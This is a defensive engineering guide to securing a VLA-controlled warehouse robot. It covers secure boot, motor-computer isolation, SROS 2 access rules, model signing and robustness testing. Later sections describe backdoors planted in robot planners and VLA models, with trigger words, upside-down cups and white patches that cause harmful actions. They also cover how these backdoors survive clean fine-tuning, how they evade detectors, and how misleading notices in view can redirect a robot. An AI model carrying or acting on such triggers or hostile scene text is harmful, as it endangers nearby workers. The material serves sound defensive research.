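When the robot starts, a small program in the main chip's permanent memory verifies the start-up program, which verifies the operating system, which verifies the robot's own programs and the VLA model's file. If any check fails, the motors stay off. The model's file is by far the largest. A model with four billion parameters at two bytes each occupies eight gigabytes, so a computer that hashes one gigabyte per second needs eight seconds to check it, which is acceptable once a day at start-up.

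The cloud service may also want proof of what the robot has started. For this, a security chip keeps a running value *r* and updates it for every program before the program runs:

*r*_new = H(*r*_old, H(program)),

where H is the hash function. A changed program or a different order gives a different final value. The chip signs the result, and the service sends no tasks to a robot whose value doesn't match an approved release.

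Updates go through the same signature check, but the signature on an old version stays valid after a fix comes out. Every PolyScope 5 version before 5.25.1 contains the Dashboard Server flaw, so an attacker could reinstall an old version to bring the flaw back. The example robot therefore stores the lowest version number it will accept, and raises that number only after the new release has run properly. Until then it keeps the previous release in a second storage area in case the update fails. It installs updates only while parked at its charger with the arm lowered.

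The manufacturer's signing key needs more protection than any single robot's key, because anyone who has the signing key could install software on the whole fleet. Two people should have to approve each release, and the key should stay on a machine without a network connection.

A start-up check can miss attacks that happen after it runs. An attacker who used the Dashboard Server flaw could run commands on a controller without changing any of its stored programs, and the next start-up check would find nothing wrong. A restart would remove any of the attacker's code that existed only in working memory, but it wouldn't fix the flaw.

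### Separating the model's computer from the motors

So far, the example robot has run its model, its ROS 2 programs and its network services on one computer. An intruder with full rights on that computer also controls the motors. The builder therefore moves motor control to a second, smaller computer with no radio and no connection to the warehouse network. A cable links it to the main computer, and it accepts only one kind of message, a fixed-length list of target positions and speeds. A separate layer of middleware rules determines which program on the main computer may send that list. The motor computer checks the signatures on its own updates and installs them only after a technician presses a button inside the housing.

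The fixed format also keeps the code that reads incoming messages short. *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025), from DARPA, the United States military's research agency, links roughly 80% of catalogued software vulnerabilities to parsing, the conversion of incoming data into a form that a program can use. DARPA gives this figure while promoting its own tools for safer parsing, so a builder shouldn't rely on the exact number. Still, a program that reads one short message of fixed length leaves much less room for error than one that interprets free text.

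Before VLA models existed, DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested this kind of separation on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. At the start, a Red Team of professional penetration testers attacked the original machines. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that the team had six weeks of unrestricted access, including documentation and source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. The team could make the quadcopter ignore its operator in flight and then take over the steering. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, report that attackers compromised the helicopter within an hour through configuration and memory errors involving third-party components.

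The rebuilt aircraft each had a flight computer that controlled the motors and a mission computer that handled the radio link and the camera. The mission computer ran seL4, a very small operating system core that keeps programs in separate compartments. Its developers had mathematically proved that its code matches its specification. The proofs cover integrity. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains that this means a program can change data only if the access policy allows it, whatever the program does.

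Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* describes the mission computer's two compartments. One held the critical code for communicating with the flight computer and the ground station. The other held the camera software, running on ordinary Linux, and the Red Team later installed its own code there.

According to *HACMS*, DARPA's account of the programme, the Red Team spent six weeks trying to break into the rebuilt helicopter and failed. DARPA then gave the team access to the camera compartment, but the attackers could not reach or disrupt anything outside it. The engineers repeated the test in flight with people on board. Cofer and colleagues describe two attacks from the flight tests, one through an infected device in a USB socket and one through camera software that tried to change the helicopter's route. Both failed against the final software.

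The Red Team had far more information than most intruders could get, so this is strong evidence for isolation. The evidence comes mainly from the agency that paid for the work and the engineers who did it, although Cofer and colleagues also quote the Red Team's final report. In it, the Red Team called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack" and reported no isolation failures in the formally verified components. DARPA goes further, saying the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their compartment. That guarantee depends on the proofs' assumptions. Fisher and colleagues write that the programme assumed correct hardware. The seL4 proofs also leave out timing channels, through which one program can learn about another from how long operations take.

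The helicopter's flight computer ran a commercial operating system without such proofs. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer shielded it from the outside world. By the same reasoning, the builder of the example robot can use an ordinary motor controller if the path to it is narrow and well guarded.

More recently, Collins Aerospace (2025) ran autonomy software for an aircraft in a Linux virtual machine on seL4, and *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) proposes adding seL4 and runtime monitors to existing drones. Neither example shows whether this approach would work with a large learned model. Such a model usually needs a graphics processor and a large amount of driver software, and a graphics processor may be able to write directly into a computer's memory. If the graphics processor is in the same computer as the motor control, isolation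 also depends on hardware that blocks those writes. A separate motor computer with its own memory avoids this problem.

The camera software in HACMS also didn't have to steer. On the quadcopter it found objects of a chosen colour and sent video to the ground station, so the engineers could deny it any influence over the flight. The example robot's VLA model, however, has to command the motors. An architecture can ensure that the model's commands reach the motors only through one cable and that the model can't rewrite the motor computer's software, but it can't ensure that the commands are safe. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* limits the approach to systems where the architecture alone can enforce the desired property. The approach can therefore stop the quadcopter's camera software from steering, but it can't guarantee that the example robot's arm never hits a person.

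### Harm from valid users, signed models and real scenes

Many protections in this layer are mature enough to buy. Sabouri rates communication protections for four-legged robots at 7 to 9 on a nine-point technology readiness scale, where 9 means proven in use. Defences for perception and for the human operator mostly rate only 3 to 5. Much of the evidence comes from drones, cars and industrial robots, so the exact ratings may not apply in a warehouse. Still, the gap is wide enough that a builder might be tempted to spend the whole budget on this layer.

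None of these measures can judge whether a valid user's instruction is safe. In the HACMS project, Cofer and colleagues assumed from the start that an authorised user may issue any command, including one that crashes the aircraft, and they saw no straightforward remedy if an attacker took over that user's identity. A warehouse can restrict its supervisor more than an air force would restrict a pilot, but only in ways that someone has thought of beforehand. Feng and colleagues point out that an order with no explicitly harmful words can still lead to a hazardous movement. For example, a supervisor with a valid account and an encrypted connection could assign the robot a valid task that sends it down an aisle where a colleague is standing on a ladder.

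Checking a model's signature doesn't reveal a backdoor planted before signing, and encryption doesn't reveal a misleading notice in the camera's view. Separating the computers doesn't stop either attack, because the model's commands are in the correct format and travel over the cable intended for them.

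## Controlling which programs may exchange messages

Movement lists now reach the example robot's motors through a single cable from the main computer. But several programs run on that computer, including the camera drivers, the VLA model and the cloud connection, and any of them could write a list in the right format. ROS 2 can enforce rules about which programs may send which messages, but this feature is off by default.

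### How ROS 2 programs find one another

ROS 2 programs normally find one another without the central directory that every ROS 1 program registered with. The survey *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that each process (a running program with its own memory) usually joins DDS as one participant. A new participant announces itself to a group address that all the others listen on. The participants then exchange lists of the topics they publish and subscribe to. If a publisher and a subscriber have the same topic name and message type, and compatible delivery settings, DDS connects them and messages go directly from the publisher to the subscriber.

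Programs can also call a service, which replies to a request, or start an action, which is a longer job that reports progress and can be cancelled. ROS 2 builds each action out of several topics and services, so a rule about which programs may start a navigation job has to cover all of these channels.

This design lets engineers connect a laptop and see the camera images without configuring anything. With security off, an intruder can do the same, because DDS compares names and types but doesn't check who is connecting. *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets* (Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues, 2026) explains that robots on Wi-Fi without this security send velocity commands and sensor data unencrypted, so anyone within range can read them, replay them or inject new ones.

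If an intruder's program publishes on the topic that carries the example robot's motor commands, the motor program receives the false commands along with the real ones and carries out each as it arrives. The intruder's program can also call the services that ROS 2 programs use to change one another's settings, such as a speed limit.

Two common settings offer little protection. Operators often give each robot its own domain number so that its programs ignore those on neighbouring robots, but anyone can choose the same number. Current versions of ROS 2 can restrict automatic discovery to the robot's own computer. The example robot uses this setting along with the closed message ports from the previous section, but the setting does nothing to stop a harmful program already on the robot.

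### One unauthenticated message to a Unitree Go2

A single message to an open DDS topic was enough to take full control of the computer in the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two flaws that Laflamme found with a fellow researcher, Ruikai. They received their robot on 24 October 2025 and found the first flaw, CVE-2026-27509, two days later. A component that runs user-written programs accepted DDS messages from any sender, without proof of identity, and ran the code in them with root rights.

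Laflamme confirmed the flaw in firmware versions 1.1.7 to 1.1.9 and in the EDU edition of 1.1.11. In the ordinary edition of 1.1.11, Unitree had closed off the DDS topics involved, and the attack no longer worked. The day they learned this, the researchers found another way into the same component, through altered data in the owner's phone app. This second flaw became CVE-2026-27510, and Laflamme reports that Unitree released a fix in version 1.1.13 on 24 February 2026.

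Authentication and access rules on the topic would have blocked the first flaw by keeping a stranger's program from joining, but not the second, because the altered data came through an app that the robot was supposed to trust. The underlying mistake was letting a component run other people's code with full rights.

Laflamme expects the first flaw to remain in the EDU edition because of "the nature and requirements of that offering", but says this may change. Customers presumably buy that edition to write their own programs for it, which open topics make easier. Owners of an EDU robot should therefore keep it on its own network.

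### Switching on SROS 2

SROS 2 is the set of ROS 2 tools that switch on authentication, access control and encryption in DDS. The builder begins by creating a keystore, a folder that holds the keys of two certificate authorities. The identity authority signs certificates that tie each program's name to its public key. The permissions authority signs the files that list what each program may do. Anyone who has both authorities' private keys can admit new programs and grant them any right, so the builder keeps them off the robot, on an offline computer.

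The builder then divides the robot's programs into security enclaves, which are sets of credentials and permissions that one or more programs use. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* points out that all nodes in one process share an enclave. Engineers often load several nodes into one process to speed up messages between them, but if they load a third-party camera driver into the model's process, the driver gets all the model's permissions. On the example robot, each program in the permission table below runs in its own process with its own enclave. Each also runs under its own operating-system account, because otherwise one program could read another's key from the disk.

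The builder can draft the permissions from a snapshot of the running robot, in which SROS 2 lists the topics each program uses. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* tried this with two widely used packages for navigation and mapping. The snapshot tends to miss short events, such as a single service call, so the builder has to restart the robot with the permissions enforced, read the log of refused requests and add the missing permissions, usually several times. A snapshot also records what programs do, which may differ from what they should do. If a tampered driver is already publishing motor commands when the builder takes the snapshot, the draft will allow it to continue, so somebody has to read the draft line by line before signing it.

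A governance file, also signed, sets rules for the whole robot, such as whether programs without a certificate may join and which topics need encryption. The builder copies each enclave's files to the robot and sets SROS 2 to "enforce". In permissive mode, a program with no security files still starts, but without protection, so a forgotten folder can go unnoticed.

From then on, two programs that discover each other exchange certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys. Each then checks the other's signed permissions. If the permissions allow the topic, the publisher gives the subscriber a secret key. DDS uses this key with AES-GCM, a widely used standard, to encrypt each message and attach an authentication code like the one described for the technician's session.

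All subscribers to a topic normally receive the same key from its publisher, so a dishonest subscriber could use it to forge messages to the others. DDS Security has an option called origin authentication that prevents this by adding a separate code for each receiver. This makes messages longer and takes more computing time, so a builder might use it only on topics whose messages lead to movement.

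### Permissions for the example robot

The VLA model may publish only proposed movements. Only the limiting component, which checks each movement and reduces it if necessary, may publish motor commands. This component runs on the separate motor computer, and a small link program on the main computer sends it the proposals through the cable. The table lists every program's permissions, and anything not listed is forbidden.

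| Program | May publish | May subscribe to |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and LiDAR drivers | Images, distances | Nothing |
| Cloud connection | Tasks | Robot state |
| VLA model | Proposed movements | Images, tasks, robot state |
| Link program | Robot state received from the motor computer | Proposed movements |
| Runtime monitor | Alarms | Images, distances, proposed movements, robot state |
| Limiting component | Motor commands | Proposals from the cable, robot state |
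| Motor program | Robot state | Motor commands |

Without the rule on motor commands, a faulty or hijacked program could bypass the limiting component by publishing straight to the motors, even if that component reduced every movement it received to a safe speed. Security engineers call the required property complete mediation, which means that every request has to pass through the check. The rule also helps the people who test the robot, because they can examine one program's output instead of searching for every program that might move an arm.

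Feng and colleagues give similar advice for robots run by language models. They want the model to propose goals or plans and independent components to verify them, with the model's outputs treated "as untrusted suggestions rather than executable commands". A VLA model proposes joint angles and speeds, which are more detailed than a plan, but independent components can verify these too.

Services need access rules as well. If the cloud connection could call the service that changes the limiting component's settings, someone with a stolen cloud password might raise the speed limit without publishing a motor command. On the example robot, no program may change those settings over ROS 2. A technician changes them at the motor computer.

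A builder can check all the permissions by drawing each program as a dot, with an arrow to every program it can send messages to or whose services it can call. The builder then erases the limiting component. If any chain of arrows still leads to the motor program, commands can bypass the limits. An engineer can easily create such a chain by letting a diagnostic tool publish motor commands to test the wheels. If that tool also accepts requests from the cloud connection, the cloud has a route to the wheels. A short program can repeat the check whenever someone changes a permission file.

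Permissions protect the robot only if the keys are stored on separate computers. An intruder with root access to the main computer can use every key on it, and can therefore impersonate the model and publish any proposed movement. But the key for motor commands is stored only in the motor computer's own keystore, so these proposals must still pass through the limiting component.

### How much delay security adds

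Encryption and authentication add delay, and teams often cite this as a reason to leave them off. Gonzales and colleagues argue that the overhead of DDS Security degrades the tight control loops of robots with small computers. Published measurements vary so widely that they can support almost any view of this overhead.

*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* compared average delays over 1,000,000 samples. DDS Security raised the average to 1.55 times that of unprotected ROS 2, a VPN raised it to 3.06 times, and using both raised it to 4.19 times. *Comparison of Middlewares in Edge-to-Edge and Edge-to-Cloud Communication for Distributed ROS2 Systems* (2023) found a much smaller effect with messages of about one kilobyte. The average delay rose from 72.11 to 77.35 milliseconds, or about 7%, and processor load hardly changed.

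These results need not conflict, because the relative increase depends heavily on the delay without security. If an unprotected message takes 0.2 milliseconds and encryption adds 0.11, the delay rises by 55%. Adding the same 0.11 milliseconds to a 72-millisecond delay would raise it by less than 0.2%. Messages that stay within one robot are usually fast, so a large percentage increase may still add very little time.

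The delay added by encryption and checking also depends on message size. Each message carries a fixed overhead, and *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026), which tested DDS in a medical system over cable and Wi-Fi, found that this raised the average delay of small messages, noticeably at 32 bytes. Protecting a batch of messages together reduced the overhead. Batching suits sensor logs better than motor commands, because a command would have to wait for the batch to fill. For large messages, the delay depends mainly on the amount of data. A raw colour image of 1280 by 720 pixels is about 2.8 megabytes, so a computer that encrypts one gigabyte per second needs about 2.8 milliseconds for each image.

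The delay also depends on the software version. *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018) found that SROS 2 nearly doubled the delay in some cases on a wired network, and that a VPN was usually faster. The later thesis found the reverse. Old measurements are therefore a poor guide to how a current robot will perform, even when they come from the same family of software.

ROS 2 itself can add about as much delay as encryption does. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) summarises tests by Kronauer and colleagues, who ran ROS 2 with default settings on desktop PCs and Raspberry Pis. They measured the 95th-percentile delay, which only one message in twenty exceeds. For 128-byte messages, ROS 2 added up to 50% to the delay of DDS alone. For 500-kilobyte messages, DDS accounted for most of the delay.

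For safety, the slowest messages matter more than the average, which barely changes when a few messages are very late. The example robot sends a new action every 50 milliseconds, so a delay that affects one message in 1,000 occurs about every 50 seconds. If that message arrives 100 milliseconds late, a robot moving at full speed travels another 15 centimetres before it responds. In the medical tests, message delays varied by similar amounts with and without security, and the variation was attributed to the operating system's scheduling. This suggests that encryption may not be the main cause of very late messages, but those tests involved no robot and no large model competing for the processor.

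The builder therefore has to measure delay on the actual robot, with the model running and messages of the real size, once with security on and once with it off. A test of a million actions at 20 per second takes about 14 hours. The useful results are the average delay, the delay that one message in 1,000 exceeds, and the longest delay, which the builder can compare with the time available for the robot to stop.

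If the delay is too long, the builder rarely needs to turn security off altogether. Motor commands must be protected against forgery but seldom need to be secret, and DDS Security can authenticate some topics without encrypting them. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* notes that the SROS 2 tools make it difficult to set authentication and encryption separately, so the builder may have to edit the governance file by hand and sign it again. The VPN is easier to remove, since the example robot's ROS 2 messages never leave the robot.

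### Flaws found in SROS 2, and finer rules

Sabouri describes design flaws in SROS 2 that researchers reported in 2022, including ways for a program to keep access it should have lost. Feng and colleagues, who attribute the work to Deng and colleagues, write that the maintainers acknowledged and mitigated the flaws.

A permission is hard to withdraw because the signature on the old permission file stays valid until the file's end date. An intruder can restore the old right by putting back a file that the builder has since replaced with a stricter one. Short validity periods limit this, but a program whose file has expired can't join, and a builder whose robot stops working for that reason has a strong incentive to set a much longer period next time. If a key has leaked, the builder can replace the certificate authority, which invalidates all the old files at once, but must then issue new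 ones for every program. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* lists certificate and key renewal among the parts of SROS 2 that need improvement.

The thesis also warns of numerous vulnerabilities in DDS products and of unresolved problems in the DDS Security standard itself. A DDS program has to read an unknown sender's first packets before it can reject them, so attackers may be able to exploit an error in the code that reads them even when every security feature is on. The example robot therefore also keeps its message ports closed to the warehouse network.

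Other researchers want rules that cover more than single topics. A permission file can allow a program to read images and publish status reports, but it can't stop the program from hiding parts of an image in a report. Information-flow control tracks where data may go after a program receives it. Feng and colleagues describe a recent proposal for ROS 2 in which each program carries a declaration of what it publishes and subscribes to. Cryptography binds the declaration to the program, and the robot checks it at start-up. If someone altered a driver to publish motor commands, it would no longer match its declaration, but a driver that was malicious from the start could still misuse the topics it declared.

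*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) adds rules about the order of events. Its software follows each ROS 2 action from the request to the result or cancellation and can intervene if a step breaks a rule. On the example robot, a rule might forbid an arm action until the base has finished its own action. A permission file can't express this rule, because both actions are allowed and only their order is wrong.

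### Authentic messages can be false

A valid signature or authentication code proves that a message came from someone who holds the right key and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the message is true. If a wheel sensor slips on its shaft, the motor program will report that the robot is standing still while it rolls towards a shelf. The report will have a valid code, be on a permitted topic and arrive on time.

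An attacker can exploit the same gap by altering data before the middleware protects it. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, 2026) showed on a real robot arm with SROS 2 enabled that authenticated messages can contain false information about what the robot is doing.

Stronger encryption would not help in either case, because the data is already wrong before it is encrypted. A builder can reduce the risk by keeping untrusted packages out of the processes that report the robot's state. To detect a false report, the robot needs a second source of information that the same fault or intruder can't affect, such as an independent sensor that measures the distance to the shelf.

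## Checking the AI model before it is installed

The network and middleware rules control what enters and leaves the example robot's VLA model, but they don't test whether the model will mistake a glove for a crate or react to a hidden trigger. The builder therefore has to examine the model itself, starting with where it came from.

### Recording the origin and signing the files

The AI model is a base model published by another organisation and trained further on demonstrations that the builder recorded in the warehouse. The builder writes down the publisher, version and hash of the base model, who recorded the demonstrations and when, and the software and settings of each training run. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a paper on the supply chain of language models, cites a standard format for such records, the machine-learning bill of materials from the CycloneDX project.

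If a simulator or video generator produced some of the demonstrations, the record has to include that tool too. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, warn that one compromised generator can create many poisoned demonstrations and contaminate models that were not exposed to the original attack.

The record can't prove that the listed data produced the model. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), current methods lack an efficient way to bind training data to a finished model cryptographically. The record is most useful later, for example when someone finds a backdoor in the base model and the builder needs to look up every robot that runs a model derived from it.

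The builder then checks the publisher's signature. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes a common format, OpenSSF Model Signing, in which the signature covers a hash of each file in a model's folder. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but checking the signatures on download is still a manual step. The builder therefore needs a script that rejects any download without a valid signature.

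The signature has to cover the whole folder. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) found that publishers often sign only some files, such as the weights (the numbers a model learned in training), while other people keep editing the templates and settings. In a VLA model, a small settings file commonly holds the numbers used to convert the network's output into physical distances. If someone triples one of those numbers, the arm moves three times as far, even though the signed weights are unchanged. Signing the whole folder, and checking the signature when the model runs, blocks the attack in that paper.

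Further training changes the model's weights, and so does rounding them to make the model faster, so the publisher's signature no longer matches. The builder therefore signs the final files with a separate key and keeps the publisher's signature in the record. All the tests below use these final files because a faster version of a model can behave differently from the original.

Loading some model files can also run malicious code on the computer. Files in Python's pickle format, long a common way to distribute models, can contain commands that run as soon as a program loads them. The safetensors format contains only numbers and a short description of them. The builder accepts only formats that, like safetensors, contain no commands, and refuses models that need downloaded program code unless someone has read the code. The builder converts any pickle files on an isolated computer that holds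 no keys.

A valid signature shows only that the files have not changed since they were signed, so a model that already had a backdoor at that point still passes these checks.

### Changing the light, the camera, the objects and the words

Developers usually report a model's success rate in the conditions it was trained for. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed those conditions by varying seven factors, one at a time, in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The ten models tested included several versions of OpenVLA and π0, two well-known open models. The second column of the table averages the reported drops in success rate across all ten models, and the last two columns give the success rates of two of the models after each change.

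| What changed | Average loss of success, ten models | OpenVLA-OFT (97.1% unchanged) | π0 (94.2% unchanged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 62 points | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 60 points | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Image noise and blur | 40 points | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | 30 points | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Lighting | 30 points | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 points | 81.5% | 61.0% |
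| Background | 23 points | 92.4% | 78.5% |

Not all of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest were small. They turned the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, which a knock from a shelf could do, but they also moved it up to twice as far away. The averages therefore probably overstate how much performance would drop after a camera was bumped. They also ran the tests in simulation, with an arm that didn't drive around, so the results are better evidence of which changes a builder should test than of how much performance would drop in a warehouse.

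The models lost little performance on reworded instructions because they had learned which movement belongs to which scene and largely ignored the words. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well on one group of tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, with both in the scene, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to fetch the soup. A builder can repeat this test by asking for the red crate in a scene where the training demonstrations always used the blue one. A model that fails the test may also ignore "stop", so the supervisor's stop command must not depend on the model.

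Moving the target object also lowered several models' success rates much more than adding distracting objects did, which suggests that these models had memorised positions. When the main camera was moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of trials with a second camera on the arm's wrist and in 16.8% without one.

Training on more varied data helps with some changes more than others. Fei and colleagues trained one version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 additional demonstrations with such changes, and its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting pose. The builder also has to keep some kinds of change out of the training data, because testing the model on changes it was trained on shows little about how it handles new ones.

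Newer models can still fail when the camera moves. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a model whose success rate did not fall when the instructions were reworded and fell only 1.6 percentage points under different lighting. Moving the camera reduced its success rate by 78.8 points, to 9.8%.

For the example robot, the builder can borrow a design from *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), which runs each starting scene twice, once unchanged and once with a single change. Pairs in which only the changed run fails show what the change did. That study used 20 pairs for each task and condition, so a single run shifts the result by five percentage points, and a harmful change can look harmless by chance. Simulation allows many more runs. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) covers 28 tasks and 19 kinds of change, and can complete 200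 runs of each combination in under half a day. It also reports that simulation results correlated strongly with results on real hardware.

The builder also needs scenes with several changes at once, such as an evening shift in the warehouse with dim light, a slightly turned camera and a crate in an unusual place. Fei and colleagues compared pairs of changes over 2,000 trials each and found that two changes together did more damage than expected from their separate effects.

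Task success alone is also too generous a measure. *RoboInF* (2026) scored whether robots finished a task and, separately, whether they also followed the requirements on how to do it. One model finished 77.9% of its tasks but finished only 42.2% while following the requirements. If the example robot delivers the crate but brushes past a worker on the way, the builder's test has to count that as a failure, even though an ordinary benchmark would count it as a success.

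Hostile inputs need their own trials. These should include the flyer that made a robot dog raise its fists, notices on shelves that contradict the supervisor, and typed instructions that ask for something dangerous in harmless words. Gong and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers used prompts to make robots controlled by language models, including a Unitree Go2, behave harmfully. The results of these trials should not be averaged. If one notice makes the arm swing at a dummy, the model fails, even if 99 other notices had no effect.

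### How much 300 successful trials prove

Suppose the robot completes 300 trials in ordinary scenes without a dangerous movement. If the true probability of a dangerous movement is *p* per task, and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing none in 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The builder looks for the value of *p* at which such a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

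The 95% upper limit is therefore about 1% per task. For *n* trials without a failure, the limit is approximately 3/*n*. If one of the 300 trials had failed, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

A fleet that performs 1,000 tasks a day could then have up to about 10 dangerous movements a day without contradicting the test result. The true number may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. To bring the limit down to one a day, the builder needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, and to bring it down to one a year, about 1.1 million.

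Tests on real robots are usually much smaller. *ε̃* (2026), which examines how the random starting values inside VLA models affect their movements, ran 50 real-robot trials for each version of a model. Two corrections together raised one model's successes from 14 in 50 trials to 30, but the results for one of the corrections alone were too uncertain to show whether it had any effect. Even if a model succeeded in all 50 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%.

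The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions in which the robot will work. Three hundred runs with the same crate in the same place are closer to one trial than to 300 different ones. Trials in an empty test hall don't test how the model performs around people, so a model that has never failed there may fail on its first day in a busy aisle.

Even a good sample gives no limit for inputs that an attacker chooses. In ordinary work, the failure rate is an average over all scenes *x*,

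*p* = Σ P(*x*) · *f*(*x*),

where P(*x*) is how often the scene occurs and *f*(*x*) is the probability that the model fails in it. A scene that occurs once in a million tasks hardly affects this average, even if the model always fails in it, and 300 random trials have a 0.03% chance of including it. An attacker who knows the scene can set it up every time. P(*x*) then has no influence, and the failure rate is *f*(*x*), which is 100%.

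### Backdoors that survive normal tests

A backdoor is harmful behaviour deliberately trained into a model and activated by a hidden trigger. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) tested backdoors in robot task planners, which are language models that turn an instruction into a list of steps. The researchers trained seven planners with two made-up trigger words each. When a trigger word appeared in the instruction, the planners generated the complete harmful plan in 97.3 to 100% of cases. Without a trigger word, they behaved safely in 99.4 to 100% of cases.

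Five of the planners also generated plans for household tasks in a simulator. Without the trigger, all five had a slightly higher average success rate after the attack than before it. Results for single tasks rose or fell, sometimes by more than 30 points, but a tester would have no reason to blame a backdoor, since harmless retraining can also shift results. The team then ran one planner on a real arm, with a toy knife and a toy hand. When told to serve an apple, with the trigger word added, the planner produced a plan that ended with cutting the hand. The team did not measure a success rate, but the demonstration shows that a robot can carry out such a plan.

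The backdoor was in a small set of additional parameters that adapts a general language model to one robot. The general model was clean, so checking its signature would not have revealed the backdoor. Any such add-on needs its own record, signature and tests.

Testers can't realistically search for the made-up word. A vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows ten billion pairs, and a computer testing 1,000 a second would need almost four months to try them all for one instruction in one scene. The builder can remove most of this risk more easily by having the supervisor pick tasks from a list and the robot's software supply fixed wording for each, so that nobody can insert a made-up word into the instruction. This doesn't protect any part of the instruction where someone can enter free text, such as a product name.

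Fixed wording does not protect against a trigger in the scene. *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors put into π0 with ordinary things as triggers, such as an upside-down cup or a potted plant in the background. The table shows results on the four groups of LIBERO tasks for one version of the attack, which uses the state of an object as the trigger.

| LIBERO group | Clean model, success | Backdoored model without trigger, success | Backdoored model with trigger, failure |
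|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 85.2% | 82.8% | 64.4% |
| Goal | 95.8% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Object | 98.8% | 98.8% | 73.1% |
| Spatial | 96.8% | 96.0% | 91.1% |

The last column counts every failed task as a success for the attacker. In the first row, the backdoored model fails 17.2% of tasks even without the trigger, so the backdoor can't account for the full 64.4%. In the other rows, failures without the trigger are rare, so the backdoor's effect is clear.

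The trigger was also specific. The attack nearly always worked when the scene contained an upside-down cup, but the robot's failure rate stayed near 10% when the same cup was upright or on its side. Testers could therefore put cups in hundreds of scenes and find nothing. Liu and colleagues add that a trigger may work from one viewpoint or in one light and not in another, so even a test that includes the trigger can miss it.

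The loss of normal performance is too small to serve as a warning. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 85.2% to 82.8%, the builder would need to run about 3,700 trials on the poisoned model and as many on a clean copy, which someone who downloads a poisoned model usually doesn't have.

High success in normal scenes is therefore almost no evidence against a backdoor, because a backdoored model would also pass the acceptance test if its trigger were absent. The model's origin is more informative. A base model from an identifiable publisher, trained further by the builder's own staff, gives an attacker fewer opportunities than an improved version from an anonymous account. An and colleagues consider the second route realistic because developers freely share and adapt open models.

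The builder also can't rely on further training to remove a backdoor. An and colleagues trained backdoored models for another 10,000 steps on clean demonstrations. The attack still worked in 67.7% of trials in the Goal tasks, down from 100%, and in 55.6% in the Spatial tasks, down from 73.3%. They also tried a filter that rejects movements ending far from the target. It cut the success rate of a crude attack from 100% to 17.8%, but a subtler attack, which makes the arm miss slightly, still succeeded 82.2% of the time.

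### What backdoor detectors can find

*TMT* (2026) compares eleven detectors on three backdoors in VLA models. BadVLA makes the robot fail its task when a white patch appears. GoBA redirects the robot to a different goal when a particular box is in view. DropVLA opens the gripper when a certain word and a red dot occur together. Most of the detectors learn normal operation from harmless runs and raise an alarm when something deviates from it. They were trained on three tasks and tested on others. Each cell below gives the share of triggered runs that a detector caught, then the share of harmless runs in which it raised a false alarm.

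| Detector | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's own | 100% / 0.6% | 83.4% / 8.6% | 73.6% / 0% |
| TrustVLA | 100% / 0.6% | 18.0% / 50.9% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| ReDiffuser | 100% / 4.0% | 15.1% / 0.3% | 22.8% / 0% |
| FIPER | 0% / 1.7% | 5.1% / 1.1% | 26.0% / 0% |

Two of the older detectors caught every BadVLA run but missed most runs with other backdoors. GoBA is harder to detect because each movement looks normal and only the goal is wrong. Another detector, STRIP, usually ranked GoBA runs as more suspicious than harmless ones, but at its actual alarm threshold it caught only 4% of the GoBA runs. To interpret an advertised 100% detection rate, a builder needs to know which backdoor the detector was tested on and where its alarm threshold was set.

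The paper's own detector examines the data entering the model's main network and how that data changes from one layer to the next. It clearly performed best of the eleven on this test, but *TMT* describes the comparison as post hoc, so a test by other researchers would be stronger evidence. In a real-robot test on two tasks, with 30 runs for each, it detected every GoBA run and raised no false alarms. By the calculation above, 60 runs without a false alarm are still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 5%.

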